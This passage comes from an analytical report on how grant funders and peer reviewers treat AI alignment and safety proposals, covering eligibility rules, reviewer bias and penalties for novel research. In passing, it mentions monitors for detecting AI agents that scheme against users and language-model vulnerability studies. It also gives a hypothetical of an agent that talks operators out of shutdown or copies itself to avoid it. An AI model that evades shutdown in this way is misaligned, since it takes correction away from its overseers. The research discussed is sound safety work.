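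The rules on affiliation almost reverse the usual ones. NSF expects a team to control its own hiring, spending, research direction and intellectual property, without a parent institution's approval, to reach the main phase. An ordinary university laboratory would fail most of these conditions, while an independent safety nonprofit might already meet them. By the end of June, NSF was calling this requirement an "assessment" instead of a "test", according to R&D World's *NSF's $1.5 billion X-Labs initiative promises flexibility, but leaves key questions unanswered*. Many terms were still open to negotiation.

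Legal eligibility for NSF's X-Labs program is broad, but alignment researchers may gain little from it because the call text keeps most alignment proposals out. NSF chooses the topics, and the first two were scientific instruments and quantum systems. It has since added AI for physical systems and said two more will follow. A project on safe robots might fit, but a general theory of how AI agents accept correction almost certainly wouldn't. NSF also wants teams to build technologies that can found new industries or fields, and it excludes technologies that already attract substantial private investment.

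The payment rules could also be difficult for small teams. NSF will pay only after it accepts a completed milestone, normally each quarter. A team that spent $1.5 million evenly over a year would have to cover $375,000 before its first payment.

Ordinary grants have meanwhile become scarcer. NSF made about 8,800 new research grants in fiscal year 2025, compared with 11,000 the year before, according to R&D World's *NSF bets $1.5B on X-Labs initiative to fund ‘generational breakthrough‘*. A 20% fall would lower everyone's chances if the number of applications stayed the same, and newcomers have the least reason to keep applying.

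### Winners under a private fund's rules

Safety organizations do win competitive grants elsewhere. The AI Safety Fund, which is private, has more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic donors. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 winners from more than 100 proposals. The Forum, an industry body founded by the four companies, took over the fund after the fund's first manager announced its own closure in June 2025.

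Four of the 11 winners are universities. The other seven include two AI safety organizations, Apollo Research and FAR.AI, and a biosecurity nonprofit, SecureBio. Apollo Research is building monitors to detect AI agents that scheme against their users, FAR.AI is studying how vulnerable language models are to attack, and SecureBio is testing whether AI agents could carry out tasks that enable large-scale harm.

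At least four of the winners couldn't have led a proposal to Safe Learning-Enabled Systems: the University of Toronto, the companies Faculty AI and Nemesys Insights, and Apollo Research, which is based in London. FAR.AI's project would probably have been out of scope, because NSF excluded research on adversaries. Entry rules alone would have kept a large part of this group from reaching NSF's reviewers.

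The comparison doesn't show whether the rules or the reviewers made the difference. The fund asked for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content, and many organizations outside universities specialize in these. Its announcement mentions a "rigorous review process" but doesn't identify the reviewers, who may have been more sympathetic to safety organizations than NSF's were. The awards do show that such organizations can write competitive proposals.

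Broad eligibility also doesn't guarantee that a wider range of applicants will win. AISI's Systemic AI Safety Grants were open to businesses and nonprofits, but no nonacademic safety organization appears among the winners.

### Separating the rules from the reviewers

Telling the two explanations apart would require the number of proposals from each type of organization at each stage. Suppose 100 university teams and 100 nonprofit teams have equally good ideas for a program. The table gives invented results for the universities and two possible results for the nonprofits.

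| | Submitted | Reviewed | Funded | Success rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University teams | 60 | 55 | 11 | 20% |
| Nonprofit teams, if entry rules are the obstacle | 12 | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| Nonprofit teams, if reviewers are the obstacle | 60 | 55 | 2 | 4% |

If nonprofits win only two grants, most of them may never have applied, or they may have applied as often as universities and mostly been rejected at review. A list of awards would look the same in either case.

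Real figures would be harder to interpret. If a long application form discourages all but the strongest nonprofits, those that apply should do better than universities, so an equal success rate could hide a bias against them. Nonprofits might also stay away because they expect hostile reviewers, in which case reviewers would be partly responsible for the low number of applications. A single round would also be weak evidence, because with only ten reviewed proposals and a true success rate of 20%, nonprofits would win nothing about 11% of the time.

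The announcements from the AI Safety Fund, NSF and AISI don't give success rates by type of organization. The European Commission has published such rates for its research programs as a whole, but its categories are too broad to separate AI safety organizations from other nonprofits and companies. NSF and AISI must know which organizations applied, and they could publish totals without naming reviewers or unsuccessful applicants. A count of the proposals that NSF returned for lacking one of the four required sections would be particularly useful, because reviewers had no part in those decisions.

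## Whether reviewers close to a field judge it better

The critics would like specialists to review alignment proposals, assuming that people who know a field can tell its good proposals from its bad ones. The best evidence on this comes from medicine and neuroscience, where several studies have compared reviewers by intellectual distance, meaning how far a reviewer's own research is from the proposal. Researchers usually measure this distance by shared keywords, citations or co-authors.

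Reviewers close to a field may have better information about a proposal's quality, but they may also be more lenient or more severe than it deserves. The same reviewer can be both better informed and biased, so a biased reviewer isn't necessarily a worse one.

### Information and bias

A simple model separates the two effects:

score = true quality + bias + noise

True quality is whatever the funder wants to know, such as how useful the research would turn out to be. Bias is a reviewer's average error on proposals of a certain kind, positive if the reviewer is lenient and negative if harsh. Noise is the remaining error, which varies unpredictably between proposals and averages zero. A reviewer with better information has less noise.

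Suppose a funder has a strong alignment proposal with a true quality of 8, a robustness proposal with a true quality of 6 and a weak alignment proposal with a true quality of 4. A formal-methods researcher who works on neither subject has no bias, but the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 3. An alignment specialist adds one point to every alignment proposal. The specialist's noise has a standard deviation of only 1 on those proposals and 3 on the robustness proposal. If the noise is normally distributed, each reviewer will put a pair of proposals in the right order this often:

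| Pair of proposals | Formal-methods researcher | Alignment specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Strong alignment and weak alignment | 83% | Over 99% |
| Strong alignment and robustness | 68% | 83% |
| Robustness and weak alignment | 68% | 62% |
| Average | 73% | 82% |

The specialist is more biased but still ranks the proposals better overall. The bias does harm in the third pair, where it leads the specialist to overrate the weak alignment proposal. With a bias of three points, the specialist would prefer that proposal to the better robustness proposal 62% of the time.

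Bias changes a ranking only if it affects some competing proposals more than others. In a program devoted to alignment, a specialist who added a point to every proposal would not change their order. In Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, alignment proposals competed with proposals on robots and power systems, so an extra point for the alignment proposals could have decided an award.

Adding reviewers reduces noise but not a bias they share. In this example, the average score from nine independent formal-methods researchers would be as precise as one specialist's score. NSF usually has about four reviewers per proposal, which would cut the standard deviation only from 3 to 1.5.

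### Better information, with some favoritism

Separating reviewers' information from their bias requires a measure of quality that doesn't depend on the reviewers. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, used later citations to the work behind NIH grant applications. Li could count these for rejected applications as well as funded ones because applicants need so much preliminary evidence that they often propose nearly finished research, and they tend to publish it even if NIH turns them down.

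Li's working paper *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013) covers 93,558 applications, of which NIH funded 24,404. Li treated a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant in the previous five years. Good scientists attract more citations, so simply comparing related and unrelated applicants would have mixed the effect of closeness with that of quality. Li therefore compared applicants cited by the same number of committee members but by different numbers of permanent members. Permanent members have more influence than temporary ones because they serve four-year terms and assess far more applications, but the two groups have similar publication records.

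Each additional related permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 0.7 percentage points, from an average of 21.4%. Li attributed about 0.5 points of this to bias, which helped an applicant as much as improving quality by up to a quarter of a standard deviation. But committees also responded over 50% more strongly to differences in quality when a permanent member was related to the applicant, so having a reviewer who knew the area could reduce a weak applicant's chance of funding.

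To compare the effects of reviewers' expertise and bias, Li simulated what NIH would have funded if committees had treated related applicants like everyone else. About 2,500 decisions changed, and the funded research produced 2% to 3% fewer citations and publications. Li concludes in the published article that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from bias. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) puts the loss from excluding close reviewers at around 3%.

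This finding is the best support for the critics in the research on peer review, but the advantage is small. Committees varied much more than that, and in the bottom quarter to third, better applications were less likely to win funding. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, because members of a subfield cite one another. If related reviewers were partly predicting what would be popular in their own subfield, Li's method would overstate how well informed they were.

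The simulation also takes the applications as given, so it would miss any drop in the effort researchers put into them because they expect bias. Love's *When the Experts Are Biased* quotes Li asking whether a researcher who thinks NIH will be biased against her field will try as hard on an application.

### Experts who find more faults

Other research found that reviewers close to a field were harsher. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran an experiment in a real grant competition at a US medical school, which drew 150 short proposals for research on endocrine (hormone) diseases. The organizers recruited 142 faculty members, some who had published on these diseases and some with no connection to them, and randomly assigned each 15 proposals. Reviewers worked alone and did not know who had written the proposals.

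Reviewers rated each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10. Boudreau and colleagues measured intellectual distance by comparing the proposal's standard medical keywords with those of the reviewer's own papers. The closest reviewers scored proposals about 1.1 points lower than the most distant ones. This is a large effect, since scores had a standard deviation of 1.7 after allowing for differences between proposals and between reviewers. Ranking the proposals by the closest reviewers' scores would have moved the average proposal by more than 30 places out of 150.

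The likely explanation is that experts notice more flaws. Anyone can see why a diabetes treatment would be valuable, but it takes knowledge of the subject to see why a particular idea probably won't work. Similarly, a mainstream reviewer might admire a plan to detect deception in language models, while a specialist might remember that two earlier teams tried it and failed.

Many reviewers scored each proposal, so differences in the proposals' quality don't affect the comparison between close and distant reviewers. This makes the experiment good evidence that the two groups differ in severity, but it can't show which group judged more accurately. Boudreau and colleagues think the experts' rankings were more meaningful, especially among the best proposals, but they had no later results to check this against.

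Similarly, Krisch reported in *Tough Crowd* that the harshest critiques in a separate study often came from the reviewers who knew the field best.

This is evidence against the critics' expectation that mainstream reviewers will be harsher than specialists. If alignment specialists behaved like the medical experts, adding them to a panel would lower the scores of alignment proposals. In a program that covers several subjects, alignment could then lose awards to fields with more generous reviewers. But the distant reviewers in the experiment presumably accepted that endocrine diseases were worth studying, whereas a machine-learning professor who doubts that AI systems could escape human control has a reason to mark down an alignment proposal.

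Categories such as "mainstream" may also be too coarse. Whether a reviewer had published on endocrine disease barely correlated with the scores they gave (0.03), while the finer keyword measure of distance correlated at 0.15. Both correlations are raw and small. Still, a machine-learning professor who studies how agents generalize may be closer to some alignment proposals than an alignment specialist who works on something else.

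### Reviewers who favor their own school

A reviewer can know a subject well and still belong to one side of a dispute about it. Travis and Collins (1991) described this problem in committees that awarded physics grants, and called it "cognitive cronyism". In one case, a committee member asked for more reports because, the member said, the original referees all belonged to a "mutual admiration society". The worry was that the referees, whose expertise was not in question, shared a view of what good physics looked like.

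In *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review*, Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues (2018) looked for the same pattern in reviews of 7,981 neuroscience manuscripts submitted to the journal PLOS ONE. They measured closeness by co-authorship. A reviewer who had written a paper with one of a manuscript's authors was one step away, a co-author's co-author was two steps away, and everyone else was at least three. They converted reviewers' recommendations (rejection, major revision, minor revision or acceptance) to scores from 1 to 4.

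Among reviewers of the same manuscript, each step of closeness was associated with a first-round score about 0.11 points more favorable, after controls for the reviewer's prominence. The predicted rate of recommending rejection was 7.1% for co-authors and 20.4% for the most distant reviewers.

Friendship could explain some of this, but Teplitskiy and colleagues argue that schools of thought matter more. PLOS ONE asks reviewers to consider only whether the science is valid, and it accepts around 70% of submissions, so helping a friend brings little advantage. Co-authors' co-authors, who have even less reason to do an author a favor, still gave more favorable reviews than more distant reviewers did, probably because people close to each other in the co-authorship network agree about methods.

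Another possible explanation is that authors suggested the reviewers most likely to approve. The journal let authors suggest reviewers, and they had suggested more than half of the co-authors who reviewed their work. Closeness and prominence together explained less than 1% of the variation among reviews of the same manuscript.

Studies of grants have also found favoritism based on personal ties. In a Swedish competition for medical fellowships, Wennerås and Wold (1997) found that reviewers gave applicants from their own institution an extra 0.22 points on a scale from 0 to 4. A later study of the same competition found a 15% bonus.

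In alignment, shared schools of thought may bias reviewers more than friendship does. Conflict-of-interest rules can exclude an applicant's recent co-authors, but not people who share the applicant's assumptions. Because alignment has rival camps, a panel of three specialists from one camp could approve that camp's proposals and reject everyone else's. The physics committee could correct for this because its members knew the camps. A program officer from formal methods may not know which alignment researchers belong to which camp.

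### Why the studies point in different directions

Having reviewers close to the field helped applicants in two of the main studies and hurt them in the third. The studies differ in several ways that could explain the difference in results.

| | Li | Boudreau and colleagues | Teplitskiy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What reviewers judged | Applications for large NIH grants | Short medical proposals | Completed neuroscience papers |
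| Measure of closeness | Reviewer had cited the applicant | Shared research keywords | Co-authorship |
| Reviewers knew the names | Yes | No | Yes |
| Close reviewers were | More favorable | More severe | More favorable |
| Separate measure of quality | Later citations | None | None |

The most important difference is probably how closeness is measured. Two people who study the same hormone share keywords even if each thinks the other is wrong. A reviewer who has cited an applicant or written a paper with them is more likely to respect the applicant's approach. Keywords therefore measure knowledge of a subject, while citations and co-authorship measure a mix of knowledge and agreement.

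The reviewers' incentives also differed. NIH grants in Li's study averaged $1.7 million, and a reviewer could benefit if more of that money went to their own area. Winners of the medical school's competition received $2,500 each at the stage Boudreau and colleagues studied, and reviewers could not tell whom they were helping.

NIH committees also discuss applications before they vote, so a member who knows an applicant's work can argue for it, whereas the medical school's reviewers never spoke to one another. An expert might privately find more faults in a proposal than other reviewers do and still defend it in a meeting because they think the subject deserves money. If so, the studies could all be right about the situations they examined.

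An alignment specialist on a public panel would probably be lenient toward applicants who share their approach and severe toward those whose approach they reject. The effect of adding specialists would therefore depend on which ones the funder chose.

### How often reviewers agree

Reviewers disagree about proposals in every field, so one excellent score and one terrible score for an alignment proposal don't necessarily mean that some reviewers misunderstood it. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, agreement among reviewers of NSF proposals ranged from 0.18 in chemical dynamics to 0.37 in economics, according to figures that Teplitskiy and colleagues take from a 1991 survey of the research. Agreement about PLOS ONE manuscripts was 0.19, even though reviewers only had to judge their validity.

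Chemistry has a much more settled paradigm than economics, yet its reviewers agreed with each other less than economics reviewers did. Disagreement among reviewers of alignment proposals is therefore weak evidence that the field lacks a settled paradigm or that mainstream reviewers are at fault.

Some estimates of agreement between reviewers may be too low. *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (Schweiger, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) points out that researchers often can't access rejected proposals. Studies that cover only funded proposals leave out the obviously bad ones, which reviewers would agree about most easily.

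If each reviewer's errors are independent, the average of *n* reviews has a reliability of *nr* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), where *r* is the agreement between individual reviewers. With three reviews, reliability would be about 0.40 in chemical dynamics and 0.64 in economics. With two, the minimum NSF now requires, it would be about 0.31 and 0.54, so chance would play a larger part in which proposals win funding, whatever the reviewers' fields.

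Agreement is also different from accuracy, since specialists with the same blind spots would agree even when they were wrong.

Some of the studies that Schweiger and colleagues reviewed found no relationship between how reviewers ranked a proposal and the citations or publications that followed, and others found a weak one. Panels may be able to separate sound proposals from flawed ones, but they struggle to choose among the best. Most of the studies concern fields with far more history to learn from than alignment has.

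A specialist's knowledge also has to influence the other reviewers. *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* describes experiments in which 369 reviewers at seven universities scored 97 projects, saw other reviewers' scores and could then change their own. The researchers varied how close the other reviewers were intellectually, but this had no measurable effect. Reviewers were more likely to lower a score after seeing criticism than to raise one after seeing praise. If alignment panels work the same way, a specialist who finds a flaw will be more persuasive than one who sees promise that others have missed.

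### What specialists could know about alignment

The critics' case depends mainly on specialists having better information, but that finding from medicine is the hardest to apply to AI safety. Li could measure it because biomedical papers soon attract citations. Alignment papers are cited too, so a funder could repeat the study. But Wentworth's complaint about the median researcher is that a whole field can reward useless work. If he is right, repeating the study would show only that specialists can predict what other specialists will cite.

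Biomedical reviewers have also seen the outcomes of many earlier projects. Alignment specialists have had some feedback like this, since they know which experiments other teams could reproduce and which methods failed to find a goal planted in a model. They should therefore be better than outsiders at judging whether a project is sound and new. But they have had no such feedback about future systems, so they may be no better at judging whether the project will matter.

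The model can show how much this would reduce specialists' advantage. Suppose two alignment proposals differ in true quality by two points, and reviewers only have to judge soundness. With the same noise as before (a standard deviation of 1 for the specialist and 3 for the mainstream reviewer), the specialist would rank them correctly 92% of the time and the mainstream reviewer 68%. Now suppose reviewers must also judge whether each project will matter, which adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 3 to both reviewers' scores. The specialist would then rank the proposals correctly 67% of the time and the mainstream reviewer 63%.

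These numbers are invented, and specialists may well know something about what will matter. The gap in basic knowledge between an alignment specialist and a formal-methods professor could also be wider than any in Li's study, where even unrelated reviewers sat on a committee for the applicant's general area. A mainstream reviewer might completely misunderstand a proposal, which would make the specialist's advantage much larger.

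Specialist reviewers' advantage should be easiest to demonstrate for empirical alignment work. For example, before a team tries to find goals planted in a set of models, specialists and mainstream reviewers could each predict how many it will find, and the funder would know within a year or two whose predictions were closer. Most conceptual proposals have no comparable result for reviewers to predict.

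## Whether rigor, feasibility and track record penalize unsettled research

If a conceptual alignment proposal has no result for reviewers to predict, they have to judge it by its method, its plan and the people behind it. Most funders already ask them to do this, under criteria such as rigor, feasibility and track record. These criteria are sensible when researchers agree on what a good method is, but without that agreement even a well-informed and friendly reviewer might give a good proposal a low score. Replacing mainstream reviewers with specialists would then help less than the critics expect, because the criteria would be at fault.

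Suppose two researchers at a small nonprofit want two years' funding for the conceptual proposal described earlier, to define what it means for an AI agent to accept correction. An obvious definition, that the agent never blocks its off switch, is too weak because the agent could still talk its operators out of pressing the switch, or copy itself to another computer before they press it. The researchers plan to collect such counterexamples, propose better definitions and try to prove theorems about them. Their earlier work consists of a preprint, a small software library and a series of forum posts.

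### The criteria reviewers use

*Criteria for assessing grant applications* (Hug and Aeschbach, 2020) combined 12 studies of the criteria reviewers actually apply. Eight covered medicine and health and only two engineering and technology, so the results may not describe computer science well.

Originality was the only criterion that appeared in every study. Clarity appeared in ten, and feasibility in eight. These counts measure how common a criterion is, but not how much weight it has in a decision.

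Reviewers mostly looked for originality in a project's question and expected results, and judged its methods by whether they were rigorous, appropriate and well justified. A project can therefore earn credit for a new question, but any new method it uses has to look sound by existing standards. This would put the correction proposal at a disadvantage, because its field hasn't settled on a method.

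Hug and Aeschbach found that the reviewers' criteria broadly matched the ones funders publish. But reviewers in two of the studies also considered applicants' motivation and personality traits such as humility. Reviewers also didn't use some criteria that funders emphasize, such as strategic importance and return on investment. If reviewers of AI safety proposals behave similarly, a funder's statement that alignment is a priority may do little to raise the correction proposal's scores. Reviewers did often consider benefits outside academia, though, so they could still give credit for the harm the work might prevent.

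### Rigor

Reviewers judge rigor by asking whether the researchers will follow accepted research standards. In a drug trial, they can check the number of patients, the control group and the statistical analysis, because earlier trials have shown how each can go wrong. A trial that is too small to give a reliable answer deserves a low score, however important the disease is.

Reviewers from different fields might judge the correction proposal by different standards. A machine-learning researcher might look for experiments and a baseline, a mathematician for a theorem, and a philosopher for a definition that survives counterexamples. A panel with one of each could give the proposal a mediocre average score even if every reviewer applied their own field's standard correctly.

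Reviewers also check whether a proposal is complete. One criterion in Hug and Aeschbach's data is that "All key elements of the research are defined." The correction proposal would fall short here, as it would on NSF's form, because it can't yet supply its definition.

Even without an agreed standard, some methods are better than others. The researchers could list the known counterexamples, specify which ones a successful definition must handle, and state what would make them abandon an approach. A careful reviewer from any of the three fields could assess such a plan. If the researchers promised only to "clarify" the idea of correction, a low score for rigor would be fair.

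### Feasibility

Reviewers judge feasibility partly from the budget, the facilities and the work plan. According to Hug and Aeschbach, they also consider the applicants' qualifications, reputation and past results.

In an established field, reviewers can make a useful estimate of a project's chance of success. A chemist who plans a 12-step synthesis may know that each step works about 90% of the time. The chance that all 12 will work is then only about 28%, so reviewers can reasonably ask for a backup plan. Nobody has comparable figures for how often a search for a definition succeeds. Reviewers who can't estimate the chance of success may treat it as low without evidence that it is.

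*How scientists interpret and address funding criteria* cites research suggesting that, when competition for money is intense, expectations about feasibility can outweigh originality and make both applicants and panels more cautious. Its example is Katalin Karikó, whose applications to study mRNA, later used in Covid-19 vaccines, seemed too original and risky to most reviewers. People remember this case because the research succeeded, and it doesn't show how many equally risky proposals reviewers were right to reject.

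The article also describes a study of successful applicants, in which three of their four proposal-writing strategies reinforced existing lines of research. The correction researchers could do something similar by promising a catalogue of existing definitions and their failures. They could almost certainly finish it, which should raise their feasibility score, but the funder would then be paying for the part of the project with the least uncertain outcome.

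*Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research* (Veugelers, Wang and Stephan, 2022) describes the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private US funder that gives less weight to preliminary data and supports researchers for seven years. Its researchers produced more hits than similar researchers with NIH grants, but also more flops. The longer grants, the way the institute chooses researchers, or both could explain this. A public funder that copied this approach would have to defend the flops to taxpayers.

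### Track record

A team that has completed five clinical trials will probably complete a sixth, and reviewers can check its record quickly. Track record might be more useful in an unsettled field, where reviewers can predict less from the plan and the applicants' past work may be the best evidence available.

A short or unusual record could count against applicants more than once. If reviewers doubt that the correction researchers can deliver, they may mark them down on both team and feasibility. The Alignment Project required proposals to satisfy all five of its criteria, so strength in one couldn't make up for weakness in another. Suppose a proposal has an 80% chance of satisfying each criterion, independently of the others. Its chance of satisfying all five is about 33%. If an unfamiliar record cuts the chance to 50% on both feasibility and team, the overall chance falls to about 13%.

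Reviewers don't seem to rely heavily on counting papers, however. *Past performance as predictor of successful grant applications* (Van den Besselaar and Leydesdorff, 2007) examined 1,186 applications to the Dutch research council for the social sciences. The 275 successful applicants averaged 4.45 papers over three years, compared with 2.71 for the others, and their papers had more than twice as many citations. But a statistical model that used only publications and citations correctly identified just over a third of the funded applications. The correlation between citations and reviewers' scores was only about 0.2.

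Van den Besselaar and Leydesdorff also found that the best-published unsuccessful applicants, who averaged 6.9 papers, had stronger records than the winners. The comparison favors the unsuccessful applicants because it sets roughly their top 30% against all of the winners. Still, the council could have chosen applicants with much longer publication lists if publication had been its main concern.

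The Dutch study tested whether past performance predicts who wins a grant. For a funder, it matters more whether past performance predicts who will do good work with the money. Van den Besselaar and Leydesdorff couldn't test this because the grants were too recent for them to measure the results, so it remains unclear how much a funder loses by supporting applicants with limited track records.

The study also shows how a standard measure can miss an applicant's work. The study counted only papers in journals covered by one citation index, which left out books and put fields such as law at a disadvantage. The two correction researchers have no publications by that measure. UK AISI avoided this problem in the Alignment Project by accepting preprints, patents and products as evidence of past work.

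Reviewers may not value such evidence even when a funder accepts it. They can read a preprint, although no journal has vetted it, and they can run software or count its users. Forum posts are harder to judge. A specialist may know which post changed how colleagues think about a problem, while an outsider sees only comments and votes, which may reflect popularity. Reviewers' expertise probably matters more for these outputs than for a conventional list of publications, but this is an inference because the Dutch figures don't cover such outputs.

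### How novel and interdisciplinary work fares

Boudreau and colleagues also tested the effect of novelty in their medical-school experiment, in which reviewers close to a proposal's subject gave lower scores. They measured each proposal's novelty as the share of its medical keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the published literature.

The analysis used 689 evaluations of proposals from inside the university, for which the researchers had details of the applicants' publications. After they controlled for topic, the applicant's record and features such as length, the most novel proposals scored 2.67 points lower than the least novel on the ten-point scale, give or take about 1.3 points. Scores rose with novelty at first, but the most novel fifth of proposals accounted for most of the penalty.

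The review was anonymous, so the applicants' reputations can't explain the low scores. Doubts about feasibility might still explain them. Reviewers rated only likely impact, but a project that fails has little impact.

The penalty for novelty also didn't depend measurably on how close reviewers were to the subject. If this is true of AI, replacing mainstream reviewers with alignment specialists would not remove the penalty. However, everyone in the experiment was a medical researcher, and fields in AI may be further apart.

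In this competition, the most novel proposals tended to score lower, but Boudreau and colleagues did not find that scores for novel proposals were more spread out. This is evidence against the common view that an unusual idea divides a panel into admirers and skeptics.

The European Research Council (ERC) is a harder test, because it set out to fund "high risk/high gain" research and told its panels not to avoid risk. Veugelers and colleagues studied its grants from 2007 to 2013, when it funded about 4,400 of roughly 43,000 applications. They used novelty in an applicant's publications as a proxy for risk, partly because earlier research had found that novel papers vary more in how often they are cited and are more likely to become highly cited.

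Applicants who had published highly novel work were less likely to win a grant, and the penalty was larger for early-career researchers. The penalty also appeared among applicants who had written at least one of the 1% most cited papers in their field. Early-career applicants rejected at the second stage seem to have done less novel work afterward. Veugelers and colleagues cautiously interpret this as researchers learning that risky research isn't rewarded.

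The journal version, *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research* (Veugelers, Wang and Stephan, 2025), has "novel" in its title where the working paper had "risky". "Novel" describes the measure better, since novelty is only one part of risk.

Science|Business, which covers European research policy, reported that the analysis blames overloaded panels for taking shortcuts. If those shortcuts include counting recent citations, they would disadvantage researchers who do novel work, because novel papers tend to gather citations slowly. A reply in the same outlet argued that ERC panels generally choose promising projects and creative researchers, who then perform well compared with other researchers. That could be true even if some rejected applicants would have done better.

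Studies of other funders mostly found a similar pattern. *Does It Pay to Do Novel Science?* (2021) used data on every application to a leading Swiss program and found that researchers with novel records were more likely to apply, but reviewers gave them lower ratings and they won less often. Veugelers and colleagues also summarize a study of EPSRC, the British council that helped run the Systemic AI Safety Grants. The study found that the teams most likely to do novel research were less likely to win funding. In France, researchers with novel records applied more often to programs for new areas, but were no more likely to succeed.

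Reviewers may also understand only part of an interdisciplinary proposal. The correction proposal, for example, could draw on decision theory, philosophy and machine learning. *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success* (Bromham, Dinnage and Hua, 2016) examined all 18,476 proposals submitted over five years to Australia's main program for fundamental research. Applicants had assigned each proposal to one or more of 1,238 research fields, with a percentage for each. The researchers converted these percentages into a score from 0, for a single field, to 1, for an even mix of very different fields.

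They estimated the chance of funding as

chance = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(1.355 + 0.403*d*))

where *d* is the interdisciplinary score. A single-field proposal has about a 20% chance, while one at the top of the scale has about a 15% chance. The pattern held in nearly all fields and after the researchers accounted for the type of university. A gap of five or six percentage points matters to applicants, but it is much too small to explain why a program would fund almost no work of a certain kind.

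*What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* concludes that peer review is "probably anti-innovation". *Why can't we make research grant allocation systems more consistent?*, a personal opinion article, blames criteria based on past success or immediate feasibility, which give little weight to future consequences. The article also claims that reviewers reward rigor over innovation, but it cites both the first paper and Boudreau and colleagues, so it does not independently confirm either.

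The clearest contrary result comes from *Is novel research worth doing?* (Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues, 2022), which studied peer review at 49 journals in the life and physical sciences. It measured a manuscript's novelty by how unusually its references combined journals. More novel manuscripts were more likely to be accepted, even when reviewers were similarly enthusiastic, which suggests that editors gave novelty some extra weight. A program officer with similar discretion could do the same.

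Journal reviewers can see whether an unusual idea worked. *Homophily in grant evaluations*, published in August 2026, points out that grant reviewers must instead judge the potential of work not yet done, which leaves more room for subjective opinions. Reviewers might doubt a proposal to look for a new definition of correction, but like the finished paper that presents one.

Program officers can be cautious too, not just outside reviewers. NSF once had a program for risky research in which program officers made the decisions without external review. According to Veugelers and colleagues, an evaluation found that officers routinely used only a small part of the available money, although a number of the projects they funded had transformative results.

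### Penalty or correct judgment

Low scores for novel proposals could mean that reviewers are biased or that novel proposals are, on average, worse. In terms of the earlier model of a reviewer's score,

average score gap = gap in true quality + gap in bias

The 2.67-point gap in the medical-school experiment could be entirely bias, or it could equally be one point of bias and 1.67 points of real difference in quality. Separating the two requires evidence of quality that doesn't come from the reviewers.

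| Study | What it classified as novel or interdisciplinary | Result | Evidence of quality apart from reviewers' opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boudreau and colleagues | Keywords in proposals | Most novel proposals scored lower | Applicants' past publications and citations |
| Veugelers and colleagues | Applicants' earlier papers | Lower chance of a grant | Applicants' highly cited papers |
| Bromham and colleagues | Mix of fields in proposals | Lower chance of a grant | None |

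Bromham and colleagues acknowledge that interdisciplinary proposals may differ in average quality from narrower ones. Boudreau and colleagues could not rule out that the most novel proposals really had worse prospects. They argue that, if so, scores for novel proposals should vary more, because the outcomes of such projects do. That argument isn't decisive, because reviewers can all agree that a risky idea will probably fail.

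The ERC study comes closest to showing a penalty. Among applicants who had written highly cited papers, those with more novel records were less likely to win, so it seems unlikely that panels simply considered them weaker scientists. But the study measured the novelty of applicants' past work, not of their proposals, and researchers with novel records may have written less convincing proposals.

*The effect of novelty on the future impact of scientific grants* (Zhuang and Acuna, 2019) used machine learning to measure the novelty of 170,000 NSF and NIH grants, comparing their summaries with those of other recent grants, and counted citations to the resulting papers. Its estimates imply that papers from a fully novel grant would receive more citations than papers from a fully incremental one, by about 160% at NSF and 40% at NIH. Novel grants also produced about as many papers as the others,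 which is some evidence that novelty didn't make these projects less feasible.

Funded novel projects may do better than funded incremental ones because reviewers held them to a higher standard, or only because the quality of novel proposals varies more. Suppose quality is normally distributed with an average of 5 for both kinds of proposal, and a standard deviation of 1 for incremental proposals and 2 for novel ones. If an unbiased funder accepts everything above 6, the incremental projects it funds will average about 6.5 and the novel ones about 7.3. Zhuang and Acuna studied only funded grants, so we can't tell from their results whether reviewers penalized novelty.

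A better test would also follow the later work of rejected applicants, as Li did at NIH, and compare novel and conventional proposals that received similar scores. If the novel ones turned out better, reviewers had underrated them. The researchers would have to wait long enough to count citations that come late.

Even then, evidence about novelty wouldn't settle the critics' claim about alignment. The correction proposal might combine keywords such as "decision theory" and "AI agents", which already appear together in many papers, so a computer could classify it as fairly ordinary. It is hard to judge because researchers disagree about how to study the problem. A proposal to apply a standard statistical method to a new pair of diseases would be highly novel, but its methods would be settled. The studies of novelty suggest that reviewers may be cautious about unfamiliar ideas, but they don't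 measure the effect of unsettled methods.

UK AISI could investigate this if it kept separate assessments for each of the Alignment Project's five criteria. If conceptual proposals did as well as empirical ones on relevance and innovation but much worse on feasibility and team, then feasibility and team would be the likely obstacles. AISI could then fund some of the proposals that failed only on those two criteria and see what they produced, to find out whether the low marks were deserved.

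## What machine-learning researchers know and believe about alignment

Reviewers apply criteria such as feasibility partly according to what they know about a subject and whether they think it matters. The critics assume that mainstream reviewers know little about alignment and give it low priority. Surveys of AI researchers support the assumption about knowledge better than the one about priority.

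These surveys did not sample grant reviewers specifically. Program officers mostly recruit established academics as reviewers, while the surveys include PhD students and company researchers. The two main surveys also rely heavily on researchers who publish at machine-learning conferences. Researchers in control theory and formal methods often publish elsewhere, so the surveys may miss many of those most likely to review for a program such as Safe Learning-Enabled Systems.

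### Familiarity with basic ideas

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, about two thirds of them academics. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and about 10% responded. Respondents rated their familiarity with several ideas on a five-point scale from "Never heard of it" to "Know it well". The table gives the percentage who had never heard of each idea or had only heard of it.

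| Idea | Meaning | All respondents | Academics |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Making AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% | 30% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people | 58% | 63% |
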